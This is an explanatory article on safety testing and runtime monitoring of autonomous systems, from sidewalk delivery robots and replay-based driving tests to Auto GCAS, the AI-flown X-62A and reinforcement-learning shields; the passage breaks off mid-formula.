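# Safety monitoring and safe testing of autonomous systems among people and other agents

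## What a safety test must show when people and other agents respond

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out its own actions without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, mobile robots, and software agents that browse websites or send email. Engineers test such a system for safety before it enters service and monitor it while it works. Both jobs get harder when the system works among people or other agents, because they react to what it does, and their reactions change the situation it has to deal with next.

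A delivery robot on a pavement is a small-scale example of the difficulty. Starship Technologies operates six-wheeled robots in Britain, Estonia and the United States that carry coffee and groceries from shops to customers. They are about knee-high and weigh about 35 kg. A *hazard* is a state or action that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes, such as the robot stopping suddenly in front of someone walking close behind it. The robot's *operational design domain* is the range of places, speeds, weather and traffic in which its makers intend it to be safe. On one university campus in Arizona, this means pavements and shared paths at four miles an hour.

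A *runtime monitor* is a person or program that watches a system while it acts and raises an alarm or intervenes. In one district of Seoul, an employee of the robot company does this remotely. A *blocking monitor* can stop an action before it takes effect. An *offline monitor* is a program that reviews records of actions afterwards. In a *closed-loop test*, the people or agents around the system react to what it does.

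### What people do around a robot

In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) analysed about 12 hours of video of Starship robots in two English towns. Most people barely looked at the robots but kept making room for them. Two walkers moved into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. A window cleaner stopped work and stepped aside, then told the slowing robot to hurry up and gave it a small kick. One passer-by pulled a robot's antenna, and children stood in the way to inspect the machines. A pedestrian walking behind a robot almost fell over it when it braked at markings on the ground with no visible obstacle ahead.

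A robot's low collision count partly reflects how pedestrians behave. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) found that people in Seoul consistently gave way to robots, which rarely yielded and instead cleared a path with a car horn or a polite recorded voice. This led to near-collisions in a crowded commuter district, where people hurried along and seldom looked down. The paper mainly proposes a research method and gives no counts.

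Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, reviewed 187 hours of video from ten sites on the Arizona campus. They measured the time between a robot or a person leaving a spot and the other arriving there, and found 192 encounters with pedestrians or cyclists in which this gap was five seconds or less. In 40 of these, 38 of them with pedestrians, the gap was at most 1.5 seconds, which they class as dangerous. In twelve, the gap was zero, meaning that the two touched or part of the person's body was directly above the robot. In the dangerous encounters with pedestrians, half of the pedestrians (14 of 28) took no evasive action when the robot reached the spot first, while all ten who got there first swerved.

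*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) follows cleaning robots through a large European airport and describes a "halting problem", in which a robot stops suddenly, the people near it stop too, and nobody knows who should go first. Robots also get in the way of other robots. In late summer 2026, a group of Coco delivery robots blocked a Chicago pavement. The company said several of them had rerouted at the same moment while leaving their station (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). A test of a single robot could not have produced that jam.

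### Why replaying a recording misleads

Testing on real pavements and roads is slow and expensive, so developers of driving software often reuse recordings. In an open-loop test, the new program only proposes a path, and the developers measure how far it lies from the one the recorded driver took. Nothing in the recording responds to the proposed path. A survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), gives structural reasons why open-loop scores disagree with scores from closed-loop tests, in which the program's actions affect what happens next. An open-loop test covers only situations that an expert driver got into, whereas a program in control of the vehicle gets into situations of its own making. The test also gives a good manoeuvre a lower score when the human driver chose a different one.

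In log replay, the program being tested steers a simulated car while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that works this way, provides real trajectories and repeatable runs, but no other road user reacts to the test car.

Replaying recorded traffic can greatly distort a test's results. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt real drives as three-dimensional scenes and put four published driving programs through 656 episodes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with cars that brake when something blocks them. Under replay, between 39 and 47 per cent of episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded car drove into a test car that was no longer where the recording had it. With reactive traffic, the number of episodes with such collisions fell from 195 to 9, while the number with a collision that was the test car's fault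 rose from 113 to 139. Li and colleagues take this rise as a sign that replay also under-counts a program's own errors, but a change of that size could be chance.

Reactive traffic has its own weakness, because someone has to decide how it reacts. When Li and colleagues replaced a few cars with ones that used a simpler following rule, the collision outcome changed in about half of the episodes, compared with 5 or 6 per cent from one run to the next. The swap also thinned the traffic, so the rule alone may matter less. Their simulated pedestrians step into the road according to a formula fitted to recorded crossings, but the recordings held so few cases of a car giving way that they had to assume that part of the response. They did not check whether their traffic matches real driving. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces hand-written rules with learned behaviour. This makes the traffic more varied but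 still leaves open whether it matches real driving.

On a pavement, replay could also make a robot look safer than it is. Recorded pedestrians would step aside when they did in the recording, so a new program that never gave way would seem to avoid people who had moved aside for a different robot.

Software agents raise the same problem. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) mapped 262 papers on validating AI agents. They point out that classical software testing assumes engineers can fix the operating conditions by using stable stand-ins, while an agent depends on outside services, changing data and human responses. They conclude that tests should evaluate the whole course of action in its setting. Only 14 of the 262 papers deal mainly with how behaviour holds up over time.

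### Harm from the system and harm from the test

Letting real people react to the machine solves the problem of replay but puts those people at risk. *System risk* is the risk that the system does harm once it is in service. *Test risk* is the risk that the test does harm, possibly to people who don't know a test is under way. A simulation carries almost no test risk, but its estimate of system risk is only as good as its model of the people. A street trial needs no such model but exposes passersby to test risk. The robots in Seoul ran under a two-year exemption from road traffic rules, which the transport ministry granted to help develop the technology, and commuters could become part of the trial just by walking to work.

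The risks are greater when testing cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock note that Google's self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. Developers almost always put a *safety driver* in such cars, a person whose job is to take over or stop the vehicle. They can also expand testing in stages as evidence comes in. Software tests can affect outsiders too. In 2026, AI agents acted on real systems while being tested.

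### How little a clean record proves

If a system fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. After n trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With any higher p, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

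A thousand deliveries without an injury are therefore still consistent with an injury rate of up to 3 in 1,000. Gehrke and colleagues report that Starship had made three million deliveries by February 2022. At that rate, those deliveries would have injured 9,000 people. Accepting less confidence reduces the number of trials needed only a little. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control programs, uses the same formula and needs 45 episodes without a failure to show a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the number is 59.

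Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Tests for less severe events are feasible, since 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the reported rate for human drivers.

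The figure of 275 million is a floor, and it depends on several assumptions:

- Every mile carries the same small chance of a death, independently of the others. In practice developers change the software during the test, and strictly speaking each change starts the count again.
- The test miles resemble the roads, weather and traffic of later service, and other road users go on reacting as they did. Cheon and Shin chose districts where robots had run for more than a year precisely because novelty affects how people behave.
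- The record is perfect. By the same arithmetic, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.
- The human death rate is known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock themselves object that it is neither: it stood at 1.73 in 1994.

Answering stricter questions takes far more driving. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing with reasonable reliability that the cars are 20 per cent safer than people takes 11 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive.

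Road testing itself puts people at risk. The 8.8-billion-mile estimate is based on counting 96 deaths. Even the 275-million-mile test would result in three deaths on average if the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers. Human drivers would kill as many people over the same distance, but miles driven only for the test add to existing traffic, so these deaths would be additional. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety through test driving alone and need other methods as well. One candidate is importance sampling, which tests rare events more often than they naturally occur and weights the results to estimate the true rate.

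In tests of AI agents, independence is usually the first assumption to fail. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. One OpenAI figure comes from repeated runs of a single task, and one from Anthropic counts tasks with 30 attempts at each. Thirty attempts at one task are not thirty independent samples of what an agent will meet in use, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of attempts. A "0%" reported without a denominator is even weaker evidence, since it may be a small number rounded down. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on an agent's chance of completing a multi-step task and presents its reanalysis of a published evaluation as conditional on its assumptions.

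### When the monitor is wrong

If no practical test can rule out rare hazards, someone has to monitor the system after deployment. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, start from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. Engineers write it before deployment, so it rests on predictions that may turn out false. For each prediction, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask what evidence would undermine it, then specify what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the level that should trigger a response. For self-driving cars, one thing to monitor is the number of objects that a fleet's vehicles fail to detect.

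Any monitor can make two errors. A *missed hazard* is silence when there is danger, and a *false alarm* is an alarm when there is none. Take a monitor that catches 95 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, and suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Over a million actions it does this:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
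| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,094 alarms, only 95 are correct, which is less than 1 per cent. Catching every dangerous action would barely help, because 100 of 10,099 alarms would then be correct, which is still less than 1 per cent. Most alarms are false because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless actions.

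A laboratory test can hide all this. With the same error rates, the same monitor would be right in 99 out of 100 alarms on a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless actions. The share of alarms that are right depends on the mix of actions, so it means little unless readers know how common dangerous actions were in the test.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the monitor does next. A person who has to check a hundred alarms to find one real danger may well stop checking carefully. A blocking monitor on a delivery robot would turn each false alarm into an abrupt stop, like the one, with nothing in the way, that nearly made the English pedestrian fall. Making such a monitor more cautious could therefore put more people at risk.

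### What to ask of each case

Tests of aircraft and AI agents raise the same questions: what people monitored, who could intervene in time, what the test or monitor caught and missed, and who bore the risk. In the Arizona study, cameras recorded ten sites during selected hours of five days, and researchers reviewed the recordings later, too late to stop a robot. They found 40 dangerous encounters. They missed any that happened elsewhere or at other hours, and they deliberately excluded encounters that people had started on purpose, so their results omit the teasing that other researchers saw. The people using the paths bore the risk.

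## Backup controllers in fighter aircraft: Auto GCAS and the X-62A

When a monitor blocks an aircraft's action, it must substitute another, because an aircraft can't stop and wait as a delivery robot can. Engineers therefore pair the monitor with a *backup controller*, a simple, well-verified controller that takes over when the main one is about to take the aircraft out of the safe region. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes this arrangement, called the *Simplex architecture*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the whole has the safety of one and the features of the other.

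Hundreds of F-16 fighters have Auto GCAS, a computer system that takes over when the pilot is about to hit the ground. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that a computer flew while pilots stood ready to take over.

### The switching condition

The main controller in a Simplex design can be a person, a neural network or any program too complex to verify. A monitor predicts where the main controller's next action would lead, and a switch sends the machine either that action or the backup controller's.

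The difficulty is deciding when to switch. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish states that break no safety rule from states in which the system can still avoid breaking one. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but it cannot brake in time. Switching only after a rule is broken would therefore be too late.

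Let A be the set of allowed states, meaning those that break no safety rule. Let B be a smaller set inside A where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car this could mean standing still, and for an aircraft, flying in a safe circle. Write F(x, u) for the state that follows when the system is in state x and takes action u, and b_k(y) for the state that the backup would reach k steps after starting from y. The switch lets the main controller's action u through only if both of these hold:

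- b_k(F(x, u)) is in A for every k from 0 to N − 1
- b_N(F(x, u)) is in B

Otherwise it applies the backup's action. The main controller may take any action after which the backup could still keep the system safe, and the backup takes over at the last step where it can still do so.

To prove that this works, suppose the backup can recover from the current state. If the switch passes u, the check has shown that the backup can also recover from the next state. If the switch rejects u, the backup takes over and already has a path that ends in safety. The proof doesn't depend on the main controller, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the verification. The proof does assume a safe starting state, a backup that works and a model F that is close to reality. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model.

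A car heading towards a wall at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a metres per second squared, needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 40 metres. The main controller can take any action that leaves the car at least its stopping distance from the wall.

### How Auto GCAS pulls an F-16 out of a dive

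The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex design in which the main controller is the pilot. It is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a properly working aircraft flies into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes on its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a crash that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevented in May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity (9 g), and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the danger and ordered him three times over the radio to recover, but had no way to take control of the student's aircraft. At about the time of the third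 call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 briefing on the flight tests, shows how the system works. With details from later accounts, the sequence is this:

1. **Terrain data.** The aircraft carries a digital map of ground heights. The program scans the part of the map that lies ahead, sorts the points into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each band. The result is a two-dimensional profile of the ground.
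2. **Predicted recovery.** The program simulates the recovery from the aircraft's present state, taking account of its mass, configuration and available thrust. The simulated path consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull-up and a straight climb.
3. **Trigger.** The program compares this path with the profile, adding a safety buffer. It starts the recovery at the last instant at which the path still clears the ground. The measure is *available reaction time*, the time left before a recovery would come too late. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the designers set the trigger between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds, which is too short for a pilot to recover unaided.
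4. **Roll and pull-up.** The autopilot takes control and flies the manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt it or pull harder. The first pilot whom the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered at 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic manoeuvre would have managed.
5. **Return of control.** The autopilot lets go as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. Until then it holds the manoeuvre, which prevents control from flickering back and forth between pilot and computer.

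The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. A computer could work out a better escape for each situation, but engineers can verify a single fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training.

### Why preventing crashes came third

Although Auto GCAS is built to prevent collisions, its designers ranked that requirement third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

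"Do no harm" comes first because the backup has extensive control over the aircraft. If the navigation unit failed, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive when a subsystem it relies on has failed, during aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly or with its nose too high relative to the airflow. Some of these situations could end in a crash, but the designers accepted some missed hazards to avoid having the system cause accidents.

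The second requirement concerns *nuisance activations*. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, use the aviation industry's definition of a nuisance alert, which is an inappropriate or unnecessary alert from a system that is working correctly. An alert can therefore be a nuisance even when the danger is real. For example, a fighter pilot who dives steeply at a target is heading for the ground but intends to pull out, and a computer that takes control three seconds early ruins the attack.

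Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and they warned too often. Pilots quickly learned to tune out the warnings, according to *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998). After a decade of Air Force work, controlled flight into terrain was still the service's leading cause of aircraft loss. An unwanted pull-up is harder to ignore than an unwanted warning, but a pilot can switch the system off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do that. According to the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction*, repeated nuisance pull-ups could also distract or disorient the pilot.

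The ranking therefore makes sense even if the only goal is to prevent crashes. If pilots switched off a perfect system for half of their dangerous flying, it would prevent half of the crashes. A system that caught 80 per cent and stayed on would prevent more. The ranking doesn't suit every system, though. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where a false alarm delays a passenger by a few seconds but a missed obstruction can leave somebody crushed.

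To quantify "do not interfere", researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. The pilots started an aggressive recovery themselves when they reached the limit of their comfort, then rated its timing and their own anxiety. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds of available reaction time left. The system therefore has to act in the last 1.5 seconds before a crash becomes unavoidable, and that narrow window has to allow for errors in the map, the navigation and the autopilot.

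A stronger pull-up makes this easier because the system can wait longer before acting. Autopilots in light civil aircraft generally command less than 2 g, but LeClair and colleagues report few nuisances in 53 flights of an experimental version for such aircraft. This version could choose among several escape paths. The flights also exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

### Flying at a mountain on purpose

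Testing Auto GCAS meant aiming a crewed F-16 at the ground. According to Skoog's briefing, the team limited the risk by simulating every run first. The first real runs left at least four seconds of available reaction time, and selected runs then reduced this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds. The team stopped the sequence whenever the crew reached their comfort threshold. Control room staff monitored altitude, dive angle, bank, airspeed and the state of the system. If they called an abort, the pilot manually triggered a recovery. The team also flew separate tests for nuisances, first in set patterns and then more freely. The aircrew bore most of the risk, but unlike pedestrians around a delivery robot, they knew about the test and could end it.

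Air Combat Command, which operates the Air Force's fighters, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failure. This would put the failure rate below about 1 in 560 with 95 per cent confidence if the pull-ups had been independent and typical of later use, but they were neither, because the team repeated similar runs at chosen sites. The test had a major advantage over road testing, since engineers could produce the dangerous situation whenever they wanted instead of driving millions of miles until it occurred.

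The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to operational F-16s in 2014 and had it on more than 600 of them by 2016. AFRL credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count, in which the latest confirmed save was in July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. These results are strong because people reviewed each flight and concluded that the aircraft would have crashed. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the crashes that the system failed to prevent and those that happened with it switched off. AFRL's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes describes the system's capability, and the saves alone cannot confirm it.

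### A learned controller against a crewed fighter

In Auto GCAS the computer guards against the pilot's errors, whereas in the X-62A the pilot guarded against the computer's. The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to flight-test controllers produced by machine learning in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme.

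ACE began with dogfights between simulated F-16s. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the software moved to a real aircraft in less than three years and made its first flights in early December 2022. The X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when it first flew against a crewed F-16.

The team increased the danger in steps. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres first and then offensive ones, including nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

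Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the two pilots in the X-62A monitored the aircraft, switched between AI controllers to compare them, and never had to take over. In Simplex terms, they served as both the monitor and the backup. Flying, an aviation magazine, reports that the AI followed all of the training rules.

Edwards presents the flights as proof that such software can be used safely in aviation. They do show this, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would go wrong. With no takeovers in 21 flights, the 95 per cent upper bound on the takeover rate is about 13 per cent of flights, or one in seven or eight. This bound assumes that the flights were alike and the software stayed the same, but only the last flights involved a crewed opponent, and the engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical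 software along the way. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes a daily routine in which they updated the control software overnight and flew it the next morning.

That pace would be alarming in ordinary flight certification. It is defensible under the Simplex argument because the aircraft's safety does not depend on the software that changed. This holds only if the overnight changes leave the backup and the switch alone, and the backup can recover the aircraft from whatever state the new software puts it in. A human backup also has to notice the problem in time, which is hard for people who almost never have to act.

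### Later flights

DARPA continued the ACE dogfights in 2024. That May, an AI-controlled F-16 carrying Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

Two further X-62A programmes, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS, ran side by side in 2026. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, reports that the aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits set by its users. Such limits are the simplest kind of blocking monitor. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of checking for control inputs that would cause excessive acceleration and risk damaging the structure, which can be done without predicting what anyone else will do.

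The AI also had a harder sensing task in the 2026 flights. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target aircraft as a T-38, a jet trainer.

The Air Force and DARPA have moved the method to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit from the VENOM programme. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The kit let engineers install a new main controller without changing the jet's core software. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several AI agents in the air, eventually with more than one aircraft flying together.

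### When the obstacle can react

Auto GCAS works so well partly because the ground doesn't move, so it only has to predict the motion of its own aircraft. The same reasoning gives a much weaker result when the hazard is another aircraft.

A car that brakes at a = 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s before hitting a wall. If the wall is replaced by a vehicle that can accelerate towards the car at up to b, the closing speed v falls at a rate of only a − b in the worst case, and the distance needed grows from v²/2a to v²/2(a − b). With b = 2.5 m/s², that distance doubles to 80 metres. If b equals a, the closing speed never falls and no distance is enough. Aircraft can also turn, which makes the real geometry more complicated, but the X-62A's opponent in 2023 was another F-16 with roughly the same agility.

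To handle uncertainty in general, Hobbs and colleagues have the monitor consider every state the system could reach, given any disturbance within stated bounds, rather than a single predicted path. The monitor allows an action only if the backup would be safe in all of those states. For a dogfight, the bounds would have to include everything the other pilot might do. The set of reachable states would then grow quickly with time, so the backup would have to take over earlier, at distances where pilots normally fight. Designers could assume a milder opponent, but then the guarantee would cover only opponents who behave as assumed. Engineers face the same choice with *shields*, which they compute from a model of the surroundings to remove or replace unsafe actions.

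Auto GCAS can take over late enough for the pilot to accept it and still early enough to avoid the ground. This may not be possible against an opponent free to do anything, because to be certain of keeping the aircraft safe, a backup controller may have to take over long before a pilot would accept it.

Auto GCAS's fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, avoids the ground but could carry the aircraft into the path of another one overhead. The Air Force's Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System considers nine manoeuvres instead of one, but some of them could fly a low aircraft into the ground. A combined system called Auto ICAS rules those out, though Hobbs and colleagues note that the integration adds greatly to cost and development time. When Auto GCAS had already saved ten aircraft, AFRL still described its combined air-and-ground system as near transition to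 service.

A simpler alternative keeps the monitors separate and has the aircraft deal with the most urgent danger first. But avoiding one danger can mean breaking another rule, for example by leaving the permitted airspace. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes a related gap in self-driving cars, where safety filters mostly check local matters, such as collisions and staying on the road. A vehicle can pass every such check and still end up unable to finish its route without entering a restricted area.

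Avoiding collisions is far easier when the agents cooperate. At the Robotarium, a laboratory described by Hobbs and colleagues, outside users upload their own code to drive small robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. A safety filter adjusts the commands just enough to prevent collisions between the robots. The laboratory controls every robot in the arena, so the filter doesn't have to predict what an outside robot will do next.

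In the 2023 dogfights, the pilot of the crewed F-16 was an opponent but also a colleague, flying under training rules and trying to bring both aircraft back safely. The flights were a closed-loop test of how the AI fights someone who reacts to it, but they did not test a backup controller against someone who wants a collision or doesn't care about one.

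## Shields computed from a model of the surroundings

Auto GCAS needs only one escape manoeuvre, but a robot among people needs different ones depending on what the people can do next. Engineers can use a computer to calculate which actions are safe in each situation from a model of the surroundings, instead of designing each escape by hand. A shield then removes or replaces the unsafe actions.

Researchers developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the *agent*) acts, then receives a reward and an observation of the new situation. Over many attempts, the agent learns a *policy*, a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agent has to balance using the best actions it knows against trying others to gather information.

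Learning by trial and error is risky near people. Developers can subtract reward for every collision, but the agent has to collide to learn about the penalty, and it may keep colliding afterwards. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of simulated robots to reach their destinations on small maps without hitting each other. With a simple learning method, raising the penalty did not reliably end the collisions, and on two of the four maps the robots learned to stop trying to reach their destinations.

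### The safety game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from a safety rule and a model of the surroundings. They write the rule in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "next". The model can be coarse. It has to cover everything that might happen after each action, but it doesn't need probabilities.

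One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The rule is that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and that the inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. In the model, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out.

The program combines the rule and the model into a game between the system, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses among the outcomes that the model permits. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. Water doesn't try to overflow a tank, of course. Treating the surroundings as an opponent is simply a way to cover the worst case. The computation goes like this:

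1. Start with the set W of all states that break no rule.
2. Delete from W each state in which no action keeps the system inside W whatever the environment does.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

Write next(s, a, e) for the state that follows when the system is in state s, takes action a, and the environment makes move e. Each pass then computes

W_{k+1} = {s in W_k : for some action a, next(s, a, e) is in W_k for every e}.

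The model has finitely many states, so the passes eventually end. In each state of the final W, the shield allows exactly those actions that lead back into W whatever the environment does, and at least one such action always exists. A Simplex monitor, by comparison, checks whether one particular backup controller could still recover.

The game for the water tank has 602 states. Solving it produces a shield that forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit comes from the computation and was not written into the rule. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, which is safe starting from 93 litres but would fill the tank starting from 94.

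### A robot and a person in a corridor

Suppose a robot and a person stand d cells apart in a long corridor. At each step, each can move one cell or stay put, and a gap of zero or less is a collision. The table gives the smallest gap that could follow each of the robot's actions, which is the gap if the person steps towards the robot.

| Gap now | Robot advances | Robot waits | Robot retreats | Shield allows |
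|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | retreating |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | waiting, retreating |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | all three |

The computation deletes nothing here because the robot can always keep the gap by retreating. The shield lets the robot advance from d = 3, wait from d = 2 and retreat from d = 1.

If the person can instead move up to two cells per step, the gap can shrink by one cell per step even while the robot retreats. The first pass deletes d = 1, because even retreating could bring the gap to 0. The second pass deletes d = 2, because every action could bring the gap to 1 or less, and later passes delete each larger gap in turn. A robot that starts d cells away is guaranteed only d − 1 steps without a collision, so no gap is safe forever.

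A shield computed for the slower person would give no warning of this. At d = 3 it would let the robot advance one cell, and a person who moved two cells towards the robot would close the gap, since 3 − 1 − 2 = 0.

If the corridor ends in a wall behind the robot, even a person who moves one cell per step can corner it, because the person can get closer to the wall at every step whatever the robot does. The computation then deletes every state. To get a usable shield, the designer has to assume more about people, for example that they won't walk into a robot that is standing still. The pedestrian in Pelikan and colleagues' video almost fell over a delivery robot, which suggests that this assumption doesn't always hold.

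In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the system wins at once if the environment does something that the model rules out, so the computation doesn't account for that case. The proof of safety therefore covers only surroundings that fit the model.

### Listing actions or correcting them

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues call it *preemptive* if it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

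A post-posed shield works with a finished policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But in the basic design, the shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one. A robot that proposed to continue at full speed might stop abruptly when slowing down would have been enough. If the shield instead gives the agent a list of safe actions, the agent can pick the one that best suits its task. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield takes the first safe one.

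When a shield corrects actions, the developers also have to decide what the agent should learn from a correction. They can penalise the action it proposed or credit that action with the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the agent may go on proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### What the 2017 experiments tested

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on five simulated tasks:

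| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | The shielded agent learned faster |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only a shielded agent found the best route |
| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed; the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training |
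| Submarine in the video game Seaquest | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | Not given | Similar scores, and no violations with the shield |
| Water tank | No overflow, no running dry, no rapid switching | Under 1 second | Both agents found the best policy, the shielded one sooner |

These results show that a shield need not slow learning, since the agents did not have to discover for themselves the bad actions it ruled out. But the experiments provide little evidence about how shields would work around people. The only other agent in any of the safety rules was the opponent on the larger grid, which circled the centre of the map, and the shield's model of that grid was exact. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model of when each action is unsafe.

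### Allowing a little risk

A shield of this kind blocks every action that could lead to harm, however small the chance. If people might do almost anything, the shield may block every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares each action's risk with that of the least risky action available at that moment.

Let r(a) be the probability of a later violation if the agent takes action a and then always makes the safest choice. Let r* be the smallest such value among the available actions. The shield allows action a if

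δ · r(a) ≤ r*,

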